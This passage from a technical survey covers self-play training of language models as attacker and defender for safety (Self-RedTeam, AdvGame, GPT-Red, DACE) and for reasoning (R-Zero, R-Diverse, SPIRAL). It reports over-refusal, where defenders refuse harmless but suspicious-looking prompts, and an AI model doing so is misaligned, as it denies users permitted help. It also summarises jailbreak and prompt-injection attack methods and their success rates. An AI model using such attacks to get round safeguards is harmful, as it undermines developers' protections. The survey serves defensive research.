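4. Both roles receive rewards, and both sets of rewards update the same weights.

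In each role the model reasons privately before it writes, and the other role sees only the final text.

If every prompt were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything. The harmless prompts prevent this. With a as the reward for harmlessness and b as the reward for refusing only when appropriate, the defender earns:

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | a + b | a − b | −a − b |
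| **Harmless prompt** | a − b | a + b | b − a |

The attacker receives the same amounts with the sign reversed, so it can also gain reward by provoking an unnecessary refusal. Two further rewards aren't zero-sum. Both roles receive a small reward for using the required format, and the attacker receives one for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

Because the two roles pull the same weights in opposite directions, Liu and colleagues normalise the rewards separately for each role, a step they found critical. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the defender wins 90% of the time. Subtracting the defender's own average of 0.8 turns a win into 0.2 and a loss into −1.8, so the model learns mostly from its failures. Subtracting the average of both roles, which is 0, would make almost everything the defender did look good and almost everything the attacker did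 look bad.

### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe, as the judge scores it. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt, which scores −1.
2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average at equilibrium is −1.
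3. A defender who refused everything would never score below 0. The equilibrium defender could therefore improve by switching, which contradicts the definition of equilibrium.

This result covers prompts the attacker never sends, which testing on a list of attacks cannot do. But a defender that refuses every prompt is equally safe. The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, while language models normally choose their words partly at random. For a defender whose answers vary, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that gave an unsafe answer half the time and a perfect one otherwise would meet that condition, because its scores would average 0.

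A bigger problem is that training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Self-RedTeam trains the model only against its current copy, the form of self-play that cycles in rock-paper-scissors. In this game, though, the defender reads the whole prompt before answering, so a perfect defender could in principle answer every prompt well without randomising. But a network can't learn each answer separately, so training on new attacks may undo what it learned from old ones. Self-RedTeam penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, much like the pull in magnetic mirror descent, but that method's guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. The two players also share weights, so every update changes both at once, which is another departure from the theory.

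Liu and colleagues report that the defender's success rate on harmlessness settles near 100% during training, and suggest that training is therefore approaching the safe equilibrium. This is weak evidence, because a defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks also came close to 100%, a result they attribute to overfitting.

The theorem also depends on the judge, since an equilibrium defender may give any harmful answer that the judge misclassifies as safe. The gains persisted when other models did the judging, so they don't seem to come from the quirks of a single judge, though the models could still share some mistakes.

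The extra rewards for format and faithful rewriting make the game less like the one in the theorem. Liu and colleagues interpret these rewards as approximating fixed rules about which strategies are allowed, and argue that the theorem then holds against any attacker who follows the rules, though real attackers don't have to. The rules also forbid the defender to refuse harmless prompts, which excludes the refuse-everything defender that step 3 relies on. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender who refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely. That defender has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is much of what the training is supposed to teach.

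### What self-play changed

Self-play most clearly affected the variety of attacks. When Liu and colleagues instead trained an attacker against a fixed defender and had GPT-4o sort its attacks into 35 known tactics, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of them. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. Game theory gives a reason to expect this difference. An attacker always has a pure best response to a fixed defender, so it has no need to vary its tactics, but repetition works less well against a defender that learns.

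Their largest model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The table shows how often it gave harmful answers on four collections of adversarial prompts. For both trained versions, training also included ordinary conversation, to preserve the quality of their answers.

| | Original model | Defender-only training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WildGuardTest** | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
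| **WildJailbreak** | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| **HarmBench** | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| **DAN** | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Defender-only training, which uses a fixed set of attacks, achieved more than half of the improvement on every test and all of it on DAN. With a 7-billion-parameter model, self-play was still better on the first two tests but not on the other two. Self-play also produced 50% more training examples, so some of its advantage may come from more data. Unnecessary refusals rose only slightly, with the 14-billion-parameter model answering 96.9% of harmless prompts written to look suspicious, down from 99.2%.

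These prompts were all written in advance, and attacks that adapt to the model are a harder test. PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising a prompt until it works, succeeded 10.8% of the time after self-play, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%, a difference of only five of the 50 harmful requests tested. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, which may be why it helped less against X-Teaming.

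### Separate attackers and defenders

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to both the shared weights and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that writes good attacks on request is unsafe to deploy as a defender, while a model with safety training may refuse to write attacks. Their method, AdvGame, therefore trains two separate models.

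Paulus and colleagues object to the zero-sum reward because it makes the attacker's task too easy. Any bad answer counts as a win, so the attacker can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The judge compares two answers at a time, which language models do more reliably than giving scores. Paulus and colleagues show that an idealised version of this game has a unique equilibrium, but they do not show that two neural networks will find it.

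They then attacked several 7-billion-parameter models with adaptive methods. These are the success rates:

| | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PAIR** | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| **TAP** | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| **GCG** | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| **AdvGame's own attacker** | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

TAP, like PAIR, writes readable prompts, which is the kind of attack AdvGame trains against. AdvGame had no advantage over Self-RedTeam against GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for strings that needn't be readable. Liu and colleagues' own PAIR test gave 30.5% for the original model and 18.5% after self-play, so figures from the two teams aren't directly comparable. AdvGame made a second model, Llama 3.1, safer but also less willing to answer harmless prompts that look suspicious. It answered 69.9% of them after training, down from 98.8%.

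In AdvGame, each model generates its side of the training games using a running average of its recent weights rather than its latest weights. When Paulus and colleagues removed this averaging, the share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. When they kept the averaging but stopped the attacker from learning to attack, the share rose only to 16.6%. At least in this experiment, averaging the weights mattered much more than having an attacker that improves. The same kind of averaging also helped in Generals.io and Stratego.

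Other projects also train an attacker and a defender together. *MAGIC* (2026) trains two models in turn, freezing each while the other learns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that removing a model's safety training doesn't automatically make it a good attacker, so it has to be trained to attack.

### Do any of these methods keep past attackers?

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame do not keep a population of earlier opponents. The clearest example of a method that does is the red-teaming game in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It applies PSRO to language models, so each side keeps all its earlier models. The payoffs measure how toxic the defenders' replies are in multi-turn conversations, and each new model earns a bonus for producing text unlike that of its side's earlier models.

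Ma and colleagues claim that their method converges to an approximate equilibrium by relating it to Leslie and Collins's generalised weakened fictitious play. As with Neural Fictitious Self-Play, the argument is incomplete because nobody has shown that the training errors vanish. Their definition of exploitability is also narrower than the usual one, because it considers only deviations to mixtures of models already in the population. By that definition, an exact equilibrium of the payoff table has zero exploitability even if a new attacker could easily beat it.

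OpenAI instead varied the defenders when training its attacker, GPT-Red. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained it mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material, such as a web page or email, that a model reads while doing a task. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, including OpenAI's earlier models, pushed it to search for each defender's particular weakness.

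In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of both sides throughout training and tested them against one another. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, so the attacker showed little sign of cycling. Defenders became more robust when they trained against a learning attacker than against a frozen one.

Two other projects keep old attacks rather than old attackers. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) has one model play both roles and revisit its past failures, giving priority to those with low rewards and those it has rarely retried. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) identify two problems that reinforce each other. Attackers collapse onto a few strategies, and defenders forget how to handle earlier attacks. To keep attacks varied, they sort them into 120 categories by type of harm and style, and reward the attacker for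 using neglected categories. They also store and reuse successful attacks so that the defender doesn't forget how to handle them.

For each stored attack, DACE counts its successes s and failures f and estimates its chance of working as

(1 + s)/(2 + s + f).

A new attack starts with one success, which gives an estimated success rate of ⅔. Each round, the program multiplies the attack's counts of successes and failures by 0.9, so that old results matter less. It then draws a random value for each attack from the range its counts make plausible, and replays the attacks with the highest values. This favours attacks that are dangerous or whose success rate is uncertain, much as AlphaStar's league favoured difficult opponents. If the defender resists a new attack in each of the next two rounds, the estimate falls to about 0.49 and then 0.38. DACE's default settings remove an attack at that point,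 so the defender could later forget how to resist it.

A stored attacker is more useful than a stored prompt because it could rewrite new requests in its old style, while the prompt stays the same. Yu and colleagues report that their method makes the defender more resistant to unfamiliar attacks than earlier methods of training both attacker and defender did.

None of these projects appears to have measured exploitability by freezing the finished defender and training a new attacker against it. The adaptive attacks on Self-RedTeam and AdvGame search for prompts but don't retrain the attacker. AdvGame's attacker trained alongside AdvGame's defender and never against Self-RedTeam's. GPT-Red comes closest to such a test because it can query its target repeatedly and revise its attack. It succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6 in a prompt-injection test that neither had trained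 on. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. KataGo's defences, too, held against familiar attackers, but they failed against attackers with more training.

### Question-setters that return to old questions

Self-play can also train language models to reason. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets questions and another tries to solve them. A setter rewarded only for defeating the solver could win by asking impossible questions, so its reward depends on how often the solver's answers agree. The solver attempts each question several times, and the setter earns the smaller of s and 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. If six of ten attempts agree, the setter earns 0.4. The reward is highest when half agree, which suggests that the question is difficult but solvable. The solver then trains on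 the new questions, using its own most common answers as the solutions.

R-Zero's gains typically level off or reverse after about three rounds. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) traced this to a form of cycling. R-Zero penalises repetition only when questions in the same batch have similar wording, so the setter can return to questions from earlier rounds, or change a story's details while asking for the same calculation. They found that the penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose.

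R-Diverse stores past questions and uses them to train both the setter and the solver. The setter receives a penalty when a new question is too close to any single past question, or to all of them on average. The solver also practises on old questions, which make up 30% of its training set. Only the solver's use of old questions resembles fictitious play, since the penalty pushes the setter away from its own past questions.

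The method compares questions by the reasoning they require. Another model turns each question into a short program, and the method compares the programs' embeddings. There is some reason for caution, because in Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiments, programs with very different embeddings played in much the same way.

Li and colleagues report these average scores on seven mathematics tests:

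| | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| **Before self-play** | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| **R-Zero** | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| **R-Diverse, three rounds** | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| **R-Diverse, five rounds** | 52.6 | 56.5 |

After the same three rounds, the advantage over R-Zero is modest. The more important result is that scores kept rising through the fifth round.

In Liu, Yu and colleagues' *SPADE* (2026), a single model writes whole training environments as code and then learns to solve them. It also keeps a memory of past environments. Its reward for designing an environment is the difference between the solver's results with and without a hint. This reward is zero for impossible tasks, where the hint doesn't help, and for easy ones, where the solver doesn't need it.

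SPIRAL trains a model to reason by having it play both sides of ordinary zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *STRATAGEM*). It subtracts a separate average result for each game and seat, so that the advantage of moving first isn't mistaken for skill. Self-RedTeam's separate normalisation serves much the same purpose. The evidence that the skill transfers is mixed. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SPIRAL raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 42.6 to 47.0, but when Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's code, the score on one mathematics competition fell from 50% to 45%.

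*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set of games by having a language model write 26 new ones, which were checked automatically and expanded into hundreds of variants. A 4-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate a larger model's play, which raised its average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9, so imitation accounted for most of the gain. When the model imitated play on only SPIRAL's three games, with the same amount of training text, it averaged 60.6.

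GameSmith varies the games, but the opponent is always a copy of the current model, as in SPIRAL. Cycling matters less here than in safety training, because the developers want better reasoning and don't need the model to be hard to beat at games like tic-tac-toe.
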